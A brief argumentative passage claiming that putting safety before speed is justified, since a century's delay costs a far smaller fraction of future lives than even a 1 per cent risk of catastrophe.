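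The case for putting safety before speed holds despite most of these doubts, because it does not depend on how many lives there could be. Both delay and catastrophe would lose a fraction of the same total, so comparing them requires only the fractions. Whether the total is 10^58 lives or 10^35, a century's delay loses about one part in 50 million of it, and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss 500,000 times as large.
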